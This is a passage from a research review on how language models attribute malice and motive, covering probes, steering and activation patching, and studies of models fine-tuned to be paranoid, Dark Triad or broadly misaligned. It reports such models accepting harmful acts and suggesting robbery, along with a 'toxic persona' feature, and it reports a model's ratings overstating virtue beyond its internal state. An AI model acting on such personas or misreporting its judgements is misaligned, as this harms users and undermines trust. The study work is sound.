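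The method does not fully support the first part of that conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patched component carries the results of everything the model computed before it. Copying the pre-trained model's state at layer 15 into the Mistral assistant therefore replaces the output of all the first 15 layers, and only the later layers are still the assistant's own. If the gap disappears, it depended on something that fine-tuning changed at or before layer 15. That change could be in layer 15, in layer 3 or across many layers.

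The second part depends on how patching changed the ratings themselves, but the published results give only the gap between them. Gemma's assistant rated harmful side effects 9.92 and helpful ones 6.09. If patching brought both ratings to about 6, it removed the extra intent attributed to harmful acts. If both moved to 5 because the pre-trained state contained no usable judgement, patching made the model give a default answer that didn't distinguish the two cases, and it might have erased any other difference in the ratings too. The gap would be zero either way. The published gap is also the smallest among dozens of layers, and a value near zero is easier to find when there are that many to choose from.

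Raimondi and colleagues defend the method with tests on four general benchmarks, where the patched models scored on average about one percentage point or less below the assistants. Patching did not badly damage the models, but some individual scores changed more, and in opposite directions. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pre-trained model's 43%. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 53% to 59%, almost exactly the pre-trained model's result. Patching seems to have turned the assistant partly back into the pre-trained model. That would preserve general knowledge, but it could also bring back any difficulty the pre-trained model had with the rating scale.

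Obvious cases would help here too. If a patched model still rated deliberate sabotage near 10 and a pure accident near 0, but gave harmful and helpful side effects similar ratings, it would have lost the Knobe effect specifically. Researchers could also copy the assistant's state into the pre-trained model to see whether a gap appears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching can give different results, because one tests whether the copied activity is enough to produce a behaviour and the other tests whether the behaviour depends on it. They also warn that the results apply only to the kinds of prompts compared, so a patch that works for stories about companies and gadgets may have no effect on one about a missed greeting.

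Patching could be more informative in a model that was fine-tuned on hostile text from an ordinary assistant. An assistant that rates obvious cases correctly can use the rating scale, so its internal state should contain a usable judgement. If copying that state into the hostile model lowered the ratings of ambiguous scenes but didn't change those of clear malice and clear accidents, the drop could not be the result of giving every scene the same rating.

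## Whether a model represents malice or only reports it

Activation patching can show that a model's ratings depend on part of its internal state, but not whether that part represents anyone's motive. A fine-tuned model that calls a missed greeting deliberate may represent malice in the scene, or it may only have learned to give hostile answers. Researchers can look for the difference by using probes to read a motive from the internal state and steering to test whether the answers depend on that state. Wu and Shi combined these methods in November 2026 to study an ordinary assistant that attributes less malice than people do, but researchers could also apply them to a hostile model.

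### How probes and steering work

At each layer, a model's internal state for a token is a list of thousands of numbers. A probe turns the list into a single score:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + b

Each *z* is one of the numbers, rescaled so that all of them vary by similar amounts. Each *w* is a weight, and *b* is a constant. To build a probe for malice, researchers run texts with known motives through the model and save the internal states. They adjust the probe's weights, but not the model, until malicious texts score above zero and other texts score below it. They then test the probe on texts about new events.

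A probe may pass this test only because it has memorised which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. One check is to give words arbitrary labels and train another probe on those. If that probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the first learned the real ones, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents the concept.

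Another check is to test a probe on texts with misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier that only counted words. A similar test of a malice probe could use scenes about killer cells, which sound hostile but involve no malice.

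Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Steering tests for use by changing the internal state, *h*, while the model works:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the model's average state for texts that give malice as the motive, μ₀ is its average state for texts that give a different motive, and α scales the shift. At α = 1, the state moves by μ₁ − μ₀. If the model's ratings of malice then rise, they depend on something along that direction.

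### Two explanations for missing malice

Wu and Shi set out to solve a puzzle from an earlier experiment. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. In the scene, Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or informs the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

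The models' judgements of Dr Bauer's character largely followed the human ranking, but they rated his motives more favourably. On a six-point scale, they rated his intent to harm 1.07 points lower than people did and his concern for others 1.13 points higher. People rated his intent to harm 0.66 points higher when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet. The corresponding change in the models' ratings ranged from a fall of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.49.

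A low rating of malice has two possible explanations. The model may represent little malice in the scene, or it may represent malice and leave it out of the answer, perhaps because its training discouraged accusing people who report fraud. Wu and Dreher had only ratings, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

Wu and Shi gave the same scene to the assistant version of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They ran each version of the scene with 200 simulated respondents, each with a different combination of age, gender and student status. The model rated 12 statements, three for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The three statements about intent to harm were that Dr Bauer wanted to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad.

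Gemma rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points below the human level. Four Claude models tested in October 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1, also gave ratings 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. The shortfall is therefore not limited to one small model, although the researchers could inspect only Gemma's internal state.

### Seventy events, each with four motives

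The probes needed training texts in which the motive varied and little else did. Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events, with help from language models, and gave each one four endings. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. The background is the same every time: the lease forbids pets, the dog is alone all day, the tenant has a larger flat than Tom, and the two have argued about noise. Only the last sentence changes:

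- **Duty:** Tom believes that people should respect rules.
- **Concern for others:** he worries about the dog.
- **Self-interest:** he hopes to get the larger flat.
- **Intent to harm:** he wants to get the tenant into trouble after the argument.

All four versions mention the argument, so a probe cannot use it to detect malice. Three volunteers who judged the motives agreed with the intended answer 98% of the time.

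The malicious ending still contains words that the other three lack, such as "trouble". The researchers therefore added a version of each event that denied the malicious motive, such as one in which Tom did *not* want to get the tenant into trouble, and labelled it as not malicious. Another version denied that Tom acted out of concern for anyone and then stated the malicious motive. With both additions, neither "trouble" nor "not" was enough to identify malice. The wording could still leave smaller clues. In Tom's case, the denial uses "want" where the malicious text uses "wanted". A classifier trained on the words alone would show how much such clues help.

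### Putting the probe and the rating on one scale

Every prompt ended with the word "Answer:", so the next token should be a digit from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi took both measurements at that position, in the same run. For the rating, they averaged the six digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it:

R = Σ k · p(k)

For the internal reading, they applied the probe to the model's state at the same token in several layers and averaged the results. A difference between the two measurements therefore cannot come from a different prompt or from the random choice of an answer.

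Probe scores and ratings have different units, so the researchers converted both in the same way:

index = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

Here, *x* is the probe score or rating for the whistleblower scene, x₁ is the average for the training texts that state the motive, and x₀ is the average for texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest.

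Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe averages −4 on texts about duty and 6 on texts about malice, and gives the scene −3. The internal index is then 0.1, because −3 is a tenth of the way from −4 to 6. If the model's ratings average 1.2 for the duty texts and 3.7 for the malice texts, and it rates the scene 1.45, the rating index is also 0.1. A rating index below the internal one would mean that the model reports less malice than it represents, and one above it would mean that the model reports more.

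### Checking that the probe reads malice

Before analysing the scene, Wu and Shi set conditions that each layer had to meet. The probe had to distinguish the motive from others in events left out of its training. Its reading had to change by less than 0.2 when they added that Dr Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon. For intent to harm, the reading also had to stay below 0.5 when the scene included a statement that he did not want to harm Dr Schmitt. Wu and Shi tested every third layer of the model's 48, and those from 27 to 45 met all the conditions for intent to harm.

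The sentence denying harm applies the negation test to the probe, but the limit of 0.5 is generous. The layer would still pass if the word "harm" raised the reading from 0.1 to 0.4. A stricter test would require that the denial not raise the reading above its value for the original scene.

The probe also had to detect malice when a scene contained it. When the scene stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal index rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, about the level of the malicious training texts. Adding a sentence that gave him a reason for resentment, without saying that he acted on it, raised the internal index by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe can therefore respond to implied as well as stated malice, although the added sentence also contained unfriendly words.

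### Little malice inside, extra virtue in the answer

Wu and Shi had committed in advance to judging the result by two versions of the scene, in which Dr Bauer goes to the compliance office or to the authorities. These are the indices for both:

| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
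| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For intent to harm, the measurement inside Gemma and the rating it gave were both close to zero, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When Dr Bauer went to a newspaper, both rose, to 0.53 inside the model and 0.46 in the rating. Gemma apparently gave low ratings of malice because it represented little malice in the scene.

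For the kind motives, by contrast, the model's ratings showed a reporting bias in a flattering direction. It rated duty higher than in training texts that stated duty outright, although its internal index for duty was only about two-thirds of the way up the scale. It also rated concern for others as strong, although that motive was barely present internally.

The evidence that the model does not hide malice is weaker than the evidence that it exaggerates virtue. The internal index for intent to harm was slightly above the rating index in all three versions where Dr Bauer reported the fraud. In the two versions in the table, the estimated difference also lay at the edge of its 95% interval (−0.12, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.06, for the compliance office), so it is hard to rule out that the model withholds a little. When the scene stated malice outright, the internal index was at least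 0.90 in every version, but the rating index fell as low as 0.52 in one of them, so the model may understate obvious malice even if it reports faint malice accurately.

Another difficulty is that the researchers took the reading just before the answer, when the internal state must contain information about which digit is coming. Malicious texts should get higher digits on the statements about harm, so a probe trained at this position may partly detect the coming answer. Agreement between the two measurements would then be less informative. The probe cannot be detecting only the digit, because the measurements clearly disagreed for duty and concern. Taking the reading at the end of the scene, before the model reaches any statement about harm, would avoid the problem.

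Wu and Shi repeated their main test with new simulated respondents and got nearly identical results, but all of these figures are about one story with one whistleblower.

### What the model wrote in its own words

The rating statements mention malice, so a model has to respond to that idea when it rates them, but it can leave malice out of a free answer. Depending on the version of the insurance employee story, 8.5% to 16.3% of the answers from 201 people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma's completions almost never mentioned such a wish until the story gave the employee a grudge, and then more than half did.

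That fits the small internal index in the whistleblower scene. Word association could still explain the result, though, because the armchair sentence matched the grudge sentence in length but not in unfriendly vocabulary.

A better control would give the employee a grudge against a neighbour who has nothing to do with the company. The unfriendly words would stay, but the grudge would no longer explain why he reported his colleagues. If the model still mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues in most completions, the words alone would be enough to explain the result. If it rarely did, the model must have kept track of whom the grudge was against.

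The armchair sentence did change the answers in other ways. It raised the share of completions that mentioned duty from 35% to 72% when the employee reported the matter inside the company, and lowered it from 35% to 9% when he went to the regulator. An armchair has no bearing on duty, so free answers can shift greatly for reasons unrelated to motive. A test of hostile fine-tuning would need several irrelevant sentences to measure this variation.

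### Steering changed several motives at once

Wu and Shi then steered the model at layer 33. In each case they chose the push that brought one motive's average rating closest to the human level. The table shows how far the model's ratings were from people's, in points on the six-point scale:

| Steering | Intent to harm | Self-interest | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | −0.89 | +0.53 |
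| Towards intent to harm | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.78 |
| Towards self-interest | −0.05 | 0.00 | +1.15 |
| Away from concern for others | −0.77 | −1.02 | 0.00 |

Pushing the model towards either bad motive corrected both almost equally well. Wu and Shi conclude that the effect of steering depended more on valence (whether a motive is good or bad) than on the individual motive. Pushing the model away from duty, by contrast, hardly changed its duty rating until α reached 0.8, after which the rating fell steeply to well below the human level.

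Valence does not explain the whole table, because the pushes towards bad motives also raised the rating of concern for others. All three ratings rose in those two rows and fell in the last. A general tendency to choose higher or lower numbers would have the same effect, and the directions could contain one because they also came from the position just before the digit. An earlier experiment by the same researchers counts against this as a full explanation. In that experiment, a push from concern towards intent to harm changed the ratings of harm but barely changed the rating of concern. Random pushes of the same size made the model almost unable to answer with a digit.

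Researchers who steered a hostile model would therefore need to test it with statements about kind motives, and with reversed statements such as "He meant no harm", to detect a general change in the numbers.

### Registering a deliberate act

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers more models and more kinds of scene, but a different sense of intention. Yu, Kong and colleagues asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame a person bears for a bad outcome. In one scene, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that workers are inside one of two possible targets. A platoon leader who does know chooses that building. The models chose from four levels of responsibility or blame, and the most accurate, Grok-4.3, matched two psychology experts 58% of the time.

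The researchers trained probes on five smaller models to detect five properties, including whether the person acted deliberately and whether they had a duty to prevent the outcome. For the constructed scenes, they tested each probe on a type of event absent from its training, such as a drowning or a food allergy. In the three larger models, accuracy for deliberate action and for duty approached 90%, against 50% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. At most layers of those three models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only short strings of letters from the scene. They did not beat it consistently in the two smallest models, where surface wording may explain more of the result.

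Yu and colleagues also steered the models along the directions they had found. Strengthening the direction for deliberate action or duty at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers raised the models' judgements of responsibility and blame, and weakening it lowered them. The effect appeared in all five models and was more reliable than the effect of steering along random directions. This is good evidence that the models' judgements depend on something related to deliberate action.

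But an action can be deliberate without being malicious. In the tower scene, the child at the door opens it deliberately whether or not they want to destroy the blocks. A probe for deliberate action should therefore give the same reading in both cases, unlike a probe for malice. Hostile fine-tuning could change how a model reads the wish to harm without changing how it reads deliberate action, so these probes could miss a hostile bias entirely. Their main use for such a study is as an example of how to test a probe on whole types of event absent from its training. This is a more demanding test than Wu and Shi's, which left out individual events.

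### Making a model act with hostility

Steering can also make a model behave with hostility itself. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 25 characters in two groups, all run by Mistral Small 24B. To find a direction for hostility, they described everyday encounters between the groups, such as a meeting in a café, and told the model to respond with either hostility or calm. They then subtracted the model's average internal state for calm responses from its average for hostile ones.

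They tested the direction on 20 new encounters without instructing the model to be hostile. GPT-4o rated the responses for hostility from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 with steering towards hostility and 1.40 with steering away from it.

In Crick and Dodge's terms, this experiment changed how the model chose a response, not how it interpreted someone else's act. Since the direction came from the model's own hostile responses, it may also have encoded hostile vocabulary, and a rater could score harsh words as hostile conduct.

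Another part of the study comes closer to testing interpretation. Abdurahman and colleagues gave the characters statements that either asserted a threat, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or denied one. The assertions moved the model's internal state further along the hostility direction than the denials did. Since the denials also mentioned threats, the mention of threat alone cannot explain the difference. Steering the model with directions taken from the threat statements increased hostile behaviour by 0.55 and 0.78 standard deviations for the two kinds of threat, compared with 5.22 for the hostility direction itself.

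Feeling threatened and acting with hostility are therefore connected in this model. But the researchers told the characters that they felt threatened, so the model never had to infer a threat from an ambiguous act. A simple extension would be to steer Mistral towards hostility while it explains ambiguous scenes between two strangers. If it then attributed more malice to the strangers, the direction would affect how it interprets other people as well as how it acts.

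### Too little malice and the Knobe effect

The missing malice seems to conflict with the Knobe effect, which Raimondi and colleagues found in assistants including earlier Gemma models. We might expect a model that readily labels harm as intentional to attribute malice to a whistleblower.

Both findings can be true because they come from different questions. A reader can say that Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally but deny that he wanted to, whereas the statements about Dr Bauer concern only what he wanted. The findings also rest on different comparisons, since the Knobe effect is a difference between a model's ratings of harmful and helpful outcomes, while the missing malice is a difference between models and people.

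Moral approval may also help explain both results. An assistant may judge careless harm severely and credit someone who exposes fraud with good motives. But approval cannot be the whole explanation, because when Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated his duty and concern for others lower than people did, yet still rated his intent to harm below the human level. It seems less likely than people to infer a wish to harm unless the scene gives a reason.

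Researchers could test this account by asking, about the same scenes, whether the harm was intentional and whether the person wanted to cause it. An ordinary assistant should answer that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not want to harm it. If a hostile fine-tuned model answered that he wanted to, it would be adding a motive that the scene does not support. If it only rated the harm as more intentional, the higher rating might reflect a harsher standard for carelessness.

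Because the model's ratings of malice start low, hostile fine-tuning could double them and still leave them below the human level. A study of bias therefore needs to compare the fine-tuned model with people as well as with the original model.

### Testing a hostile model and its parent

To apply the method, researchers would give the training texts and a set of ambiguous scenes to the hostile model and to its parent. The scenes would need the controls for wording, including clear accidents and events without an actor. There are three main outcomes for the ambiguous scenes:

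- **The internal reading and the rating both rise.** The hostile model represents more malice than its parent did. A lower threshold or a hostile persona could be the cause, and so could threat words if the reading also rises for clear accidents that contain them.
- **Only the rating rises.** The model reports malice that the probe does not find, which points to reporting bias or a preference for certain answers.
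- **Only the internal reading rises.** The model represents more malice but does not report it, so a questionnaire would miss the change.

Scaling each model's index to its own averages could hide the bias the researchers are looking for. Suppose the parent model rates texts about duty at 1, texts about malice at 4 and an ambiguous scene at 1.5, which gives an index of 0.17. If fine-tuning adds one point to every rating, the hostile model's ratings are 2, 5 and 2.5, and its index is still 0.17. The internal index would also stay the same if fine-tuning shifted every internal reading equally. If the parent's averages are used instead, the hostile model's index is 0.5. Researchers should therefore use the parent's averages for both models and report the raw ratings as well.

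Fine-tuning may change how a model encodes motives, so a probe trained on the parent model could give meaningless scores on the hostile model. Researchers should first test whether the probe can separate malice from duty in the hostile model's internal states. If it can't, they can train a new probe on the hostile model, but a difference between the two models' scores might then come from the probes rather than the models.

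Wu and Shi had a similar problem when they compared their assistant with the pre-trained model it was built on. The pre-trained model rated the statement that Dr Bauer is a physician more than three points above the statement that he is a fish, so it could use the rating scale. But its ratings for texts about malice and texts about duty differed by at most half a point, so comparing the ratings with internal readings was uninformative. This weak response to stated motives is one more reason to doubt that the flat Knobe ratings of pre-trained models show fair judgement.

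### What a linear probe can miss

A model may represent malice even when a linear probe gives a low reading. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can miss information that depends on interactions between them. It also detects only what its training texts had in common. Wu and Shi's texts state motives plainly, so a probe trained on them might miss a vague suspicion of everyone if a hostile model represents it differently.

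The self-interest probe probably missed information in their own data. When a sentence made Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt rivals for a position, the rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 on the common scale, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The rivalry must have affected the answer through something inside the model that the probe did not detect. The low internal reading for self-interest is therefore weak evidence that the model represents little of it. The malice probe did better on the corresponding test with a grudge.

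A high probe reading can also mislead, because a probe may find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Wu and Shi could steer the model only with the difference between average states, not with the malice probe's own weights. Pushes along the probe's weights of up to five times the distance between the averages hardly changed the ratings, and much larger ones stopped the model from answering with a digit. So the direction they used to read malice was not the one they showed to affect the answers.

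A probe may still respond to wording even when it reads from a deep layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that middle layers can remain sensitive to wording even where a probe has trouble identifying the original words. The word "killer" in a scene about killer cells could therefore affect a malice reading at a layer where no probe could recover the word. Researchers have to run the wording controls at every layer they probe.

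## Models fine-tuned to be hostile or antisocial

Researchers have fine-tuned language models to be paranoid, manipulative and broadly malicious, then asked them to describe themselves, give advice or decide whether to harm someone. They have seldom asked the models to explain why another person did something. No published study appears to have given such a model a validated hostile attribution questionnaire with controls for wording. A May 2026 study comes close because it trained models to choose suspicious explanations of everyday events and then tested them on other unclear situations, but the rest of the evidence is indirect.

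### Training a model to choose suspicious explanations

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, had a language model write 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with two healthy responses and two that reflected symptoms of paranoid personality disorder. In one, a neighbour looks at your house, and a paranoid response is that they are monitoring you and you must close the blinds. The researchers fine-tuned two assistants, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to always choose a paranoid response and reply with only its number. They also trained "healthy" copies to choose the healthy responses.

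For ambiguous situations, such as people talking quietly nearby, the paranoid Llama assigned an average probability of 89% to threatening interpretations, compared with 18% for the healthy copy. Fine-tuning can therefore produce answers typical of hostile attribution bias. But the comparison doesn't include the parent model, and the healthy copy was trained to avoid suspicion, so some of the gap may come from that training.

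The training answers were digits, so fine-tuning never directly made the model more likely to write words like "threat". Yet when the paranoid models completed sentences such as "People are...", they gave more probability to unpleasant words, including "death" and "dying". Training a model to make suspicious choices changed its vocabulary, which is the reverse of the word-association explanation's assumption that a change in vocabulary produces the suspicious answers.

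Word association could still explain the choices themselves. The model had to read the responses to pick the right number, but it could have learned to pick whichever response mentioned spying or betrayal, without considering the scenario. That rule would have worked throughout training, because the correct response was always paranoid, and it would also work on a test that offers the same kind of choice.

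Results on clear accidents would help here, but Milano and Marocco report none. The rise from 18% for the healthy copy to 89% for the paranoid model is a shift of 3.6 in log-odds. If the healthy copy called 1% of clear accidents hostile, the same shift would bring the paranoid model to 27%. A rate near 27% would mean that the paranoid model still used the information about intent, whereas a rate near 89% would mean that it chose the suspicious response whatever had happened.

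The study does have good controls for general negativity. Milano and Marocco trained one further copy of Qwen to choose responses at random and another to choose negative responses unconnected with any disorder. They then gave all the copies questionnaires for depression and paranoia. These are the average probabilities of a symptomatic answer:

| Qwen trained to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
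|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The paranoid copy's low depression score is good evidence that it learned something more specific than general gloominess. A model that had only become gloomier should have scored high on both questionnaires, as the negative copy did. The paranoid copy may have learned to judge people suspiciously, or to prefer responses with suspicious wording.

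A hostile persona may also have contributed. When the researchers asked whether people were trying to harm it, a fine-tuned model's output included complaints about a boss's silent treatment and friends spreading rumours. A language model has no boss, so this output was evidently in character. Milano and Marocco argue that this was more than role-play, because the original Qwen added disclaimers when told to act paranoid and the fine-tuned models did not. However, training a model to reply with only a digit could also teach it to leave out disclaimers.

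### A bias written into the prompt

A prompt can produce an even more extreme score without any fine-tuning. In *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, Fu (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate four eight-year-old boys in eight school scenarios, with 1,920 runs. Alex, who lashes out when provoked, averaged 9.91 out of 10 for hostile attribution bias. But Fu had written in Alex's prompt that the boy's first thought was almost always that the other child "did it on purpose", and had instructed the non-aggressive boy to assume an accident. The scores therefore show that DeepSeek could follow the descriptions, but not how it would judge the scenes without them.

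One of the three scenarios meant to test attribution also leaves little doubt about intent, because a classmate pushes the boy during an argument. In the other two, a classmate bumps into him from behind or laughs after a ball hits him. These are closer to the scenes in questionnaires given to people.

Fu's simulation is more useful as a test of scoring methods. Another boy, Bailey, hurts people to get what he wants, but his prompt describes him as very good at telling accidents from deliberate harm. He scored 7.52 for dominance and only 0.62 for retaliation. A good measure of hostile attribution should give Alex a high score and Bailey a low one, although both are aggressive. Researchers who fine-tune a model to be antisocial need to make the same distinction, because their model may be aggressive without reading hostile intent into ambiguous scenes.

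### The Dark Triad models

Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for gain) the Dark Triad. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, turned questionnaires for these traits into training data. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scored higher on the trait. The Machiavellian set had 36 statements, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64, of which OpenAI's rules excluded 20. Half the answers were "agree" and half "disagree", so a model could not do well by always agreeing.

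The researchers made eight versions of each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, or 56 in all. They trained four versions of each model to show dark traits, one for each of the three traits and one for all three together. They trained the other four on the opposite answers.

They then presented 20 moral dilemmas in which the model had to accept or reject a harmful action. In ten of them, the harm was wrong both by ordinary moral rules and by its consequences. The original models accepted it in 22.3% of cases, the versions trained on all three dark traits in 44.3%, and the Machiavellian versions in 54.0%. In the other ten, the harm broke a moral rule but led to a better outcome. The original models accepted it in 49.6% of cases, and the versions trained on all three traits in 71.9%.

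If the dark models had begun to answer at random, their acceptance of harm would have moved towards 50% in both kinds of dilemma. Acceptance of harm with a better outcome instead rose from 49.6% to 71.9%, which counts against that explanation. In log-odds, average acceptance rose by 1.02 for unjustified harm and 0.96 for harm with a better outcome, so the models still distinguished the two kinds of dilemma about as well as before but accepted harm more readily in both. This resembles the lower threshold in the definition of hostile attribution, but here the threshold is for doing harm. A general preference for accepting whatever action the question proposed would produce the same figures, and adding dilemmas about helpful actions would reveal it.

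These questions test how a model evaluates a response, not how it interprets another person's intentions. The study's closest measure of interpretation is a questionnaire on cognitive empathy, the ability to detect and understand other people's emotions. The original models averaged 3.62 out of 5, the Machiavellian versions 3.63, the psychopathic versions 3.84 and the narcissistic versions 4.16. Fine-tuning did not reduce the score, and it raised the score in the narcissistic versions.

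The higher score doesn't show that these models still read people well, because they rated their own ability and nobody tested it. A narcissistic character would probably boast of understanding people, so the score may be part of the persona. A model could also recognise that someone is upset and still be wrong about whether anyone meant to upset them.

### How far similar wording explains the transfer

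Lulla and colleagues tested the traits with the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire that shares no items with the training data. They take the dark versions' high scores as evidence that the models generalised beyond what they had memorised. But some of the questionnaire's items closely paraphrase the training data. For example, the training data included the statement "Compliments embarrass me", and the Short Dark Triad has an item about feeling embarrassed if someone compliments you. A model could transfer its answer from one to the other without acquiring any broader trait.

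Other results are hard to explain as paraphrases of the training statements. Training on narcissism raised psychopathy scores by 1.20 points on the five-point scale and narcissism scores by only 1.04. Most of the narcissism statements are about leadership, looks and attention, and have little in common with psychopathy items about revenge or trouble with the law. The moral dilemmas have even less in common with the training statements. A general dark persona fits these results better than a link between similar sentences.

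Lulla and colleagues used a system prompt telling the model that it simulated personality profiles and should emulate the traits in its earlier answers, so that persona came partly from the prompt. Comparing the fine-tuned models with and without the prompt would show how much of the persona came from the training alone. Lulla and colleagues also report that the models became worse at following instructions because they had adapted to giving very short answers. The models might therefore give little explanation when asked to interpret ambiguous scenes in writing.

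The Machiavellian versions would still be good candidates for a forced-choice test, because some of their training statements concern other people's motives. The models learned to agree strongly that other people are always planning to take advantage of them, and that it is safest to assume everyone has a vicious streak. Such a belief could lower the threshold for inferring malice. Suppose a reader thinks that a share *p* of all mishaps are deliberate. The reader should call a particular mishap deliberate when the evidence favours malice over accident by a ratio of more than

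(1 − p) / p

The evidence has to favour malice by more than nine to one if *p* is 10%, but only by more than 1.5 to one if *p* is 40%. If fine-tuning raises *p* for people in general, the model could therefore show hostile attribution bias while reading the details of each scene exactly as before. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the statements about other people from the 36, retraining the model, and checking whether its answers to ambiguous scenes become less hostile.

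### Emergent misalignment and the hostile persona

Dark Triad training uses examples that express unpleasant attitudes openly. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, which may not mention people at all. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

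Car maintenance advice rarely mentions robbery, so the model cannot simply have copied the vocabulary of its training examples. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports this. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers instead of supplying examples to imitate. Rewarding incorrect answers also made o3-mini broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

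To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten strongly affected misalignment, and the one with the strongest effect was a feature they called the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

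This is good causal evidence that a persona-like feature controls how maliciously a model behaves. Wang and colleagues scored answers for the model's own malice and for promoting illegal or unethical acts, so it is unknown whether the feature also controls how the model interprets other people. Researchers could test this by steering a misaligned model away from the toxic persona while giving it ambiguous scenes to interpret. If its hostile readings and malicious advice declined together, the persona would be a likely common cause.

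The features are also too varied to represent a single villain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for a harmful "jailbroken" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen 2.5 7B represented a Machiavellian strategist, and others concerned propaganda or rigid views on gender. These features might lead a model to interpret a missed greeting in quite different ways.

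### The case against a complete change of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the effect depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. If fine-tuning had replaced the assistant with a malicious character, that character should appear whatever the question.

They ran 822 questions and the training prompts through each model before the harmful fine-tuning and recorded the internal states. For each question, they calculated the distance

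d = 1 − cos(h, m)

where *h* is the model's internal state for the question, *m* is the average state for the training prompts, and the cosine measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, greater distance went with less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The same questions produced almost no correlation in the original models (−0.07). When the researchers used a prompt to create an evil persona, distance made no difference.

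The correlation is less precise than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation between individual answers, and they reported the layer that gave the best result. But other layers showed the same pattern, and the near-zero figure for the original models makes it unlikely that the correlation arises simply because some questions invite evil answers.

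They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell in every case, by an average of 52.5%, so the form of the examples evidently matters as well as their moral content.

These results do not support simple word association either, because the distance reflects everything the model represents about a question, including its topic and purpose. Two questions can be close without sharing threat words. The results are also compatible with a persona that some contexts bring out more than others. They imply that hostile fine-tuning may affect some scenes much more than others. A model trained on hostile posts about office life might read malice into a colleague's forgotten invitation but not into a stranger's bump on a train. Researchers should measure how far their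 test scenes are from the training data and include some that are far from it.

### How misaligned models see themselves and others

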